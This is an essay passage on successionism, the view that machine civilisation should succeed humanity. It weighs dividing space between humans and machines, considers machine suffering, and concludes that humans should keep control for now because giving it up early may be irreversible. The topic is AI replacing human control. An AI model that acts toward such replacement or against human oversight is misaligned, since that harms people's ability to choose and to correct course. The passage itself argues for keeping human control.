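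One possible compromise is to divide up space. Humans could keep the Earth and the nearer galaxies, and people who want a machine civilisation could send it to the more distant ones, which most of us don't care about. This would satisfy those who only want to live among humans, but not someone who thought the distant machines were suffering, since distance wouldn't reduce their suffering. Everyone on Earth would also still share the risk of building the machines.

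Successionists can answer that nobody agreed to the alternative either. Future humans don't consent to being born, and conscious machines under our control might suffer enormously while we decide. This possible suffering is a good reason to find out whether machines can suffer and to avoid creating ones that do, but not to let machines replace us. If people keep control for now, they can still choose artificial successors in a century, when they may have known some of them for most of their lives, whereas they may be unable to reverse a decision to give up control too early.
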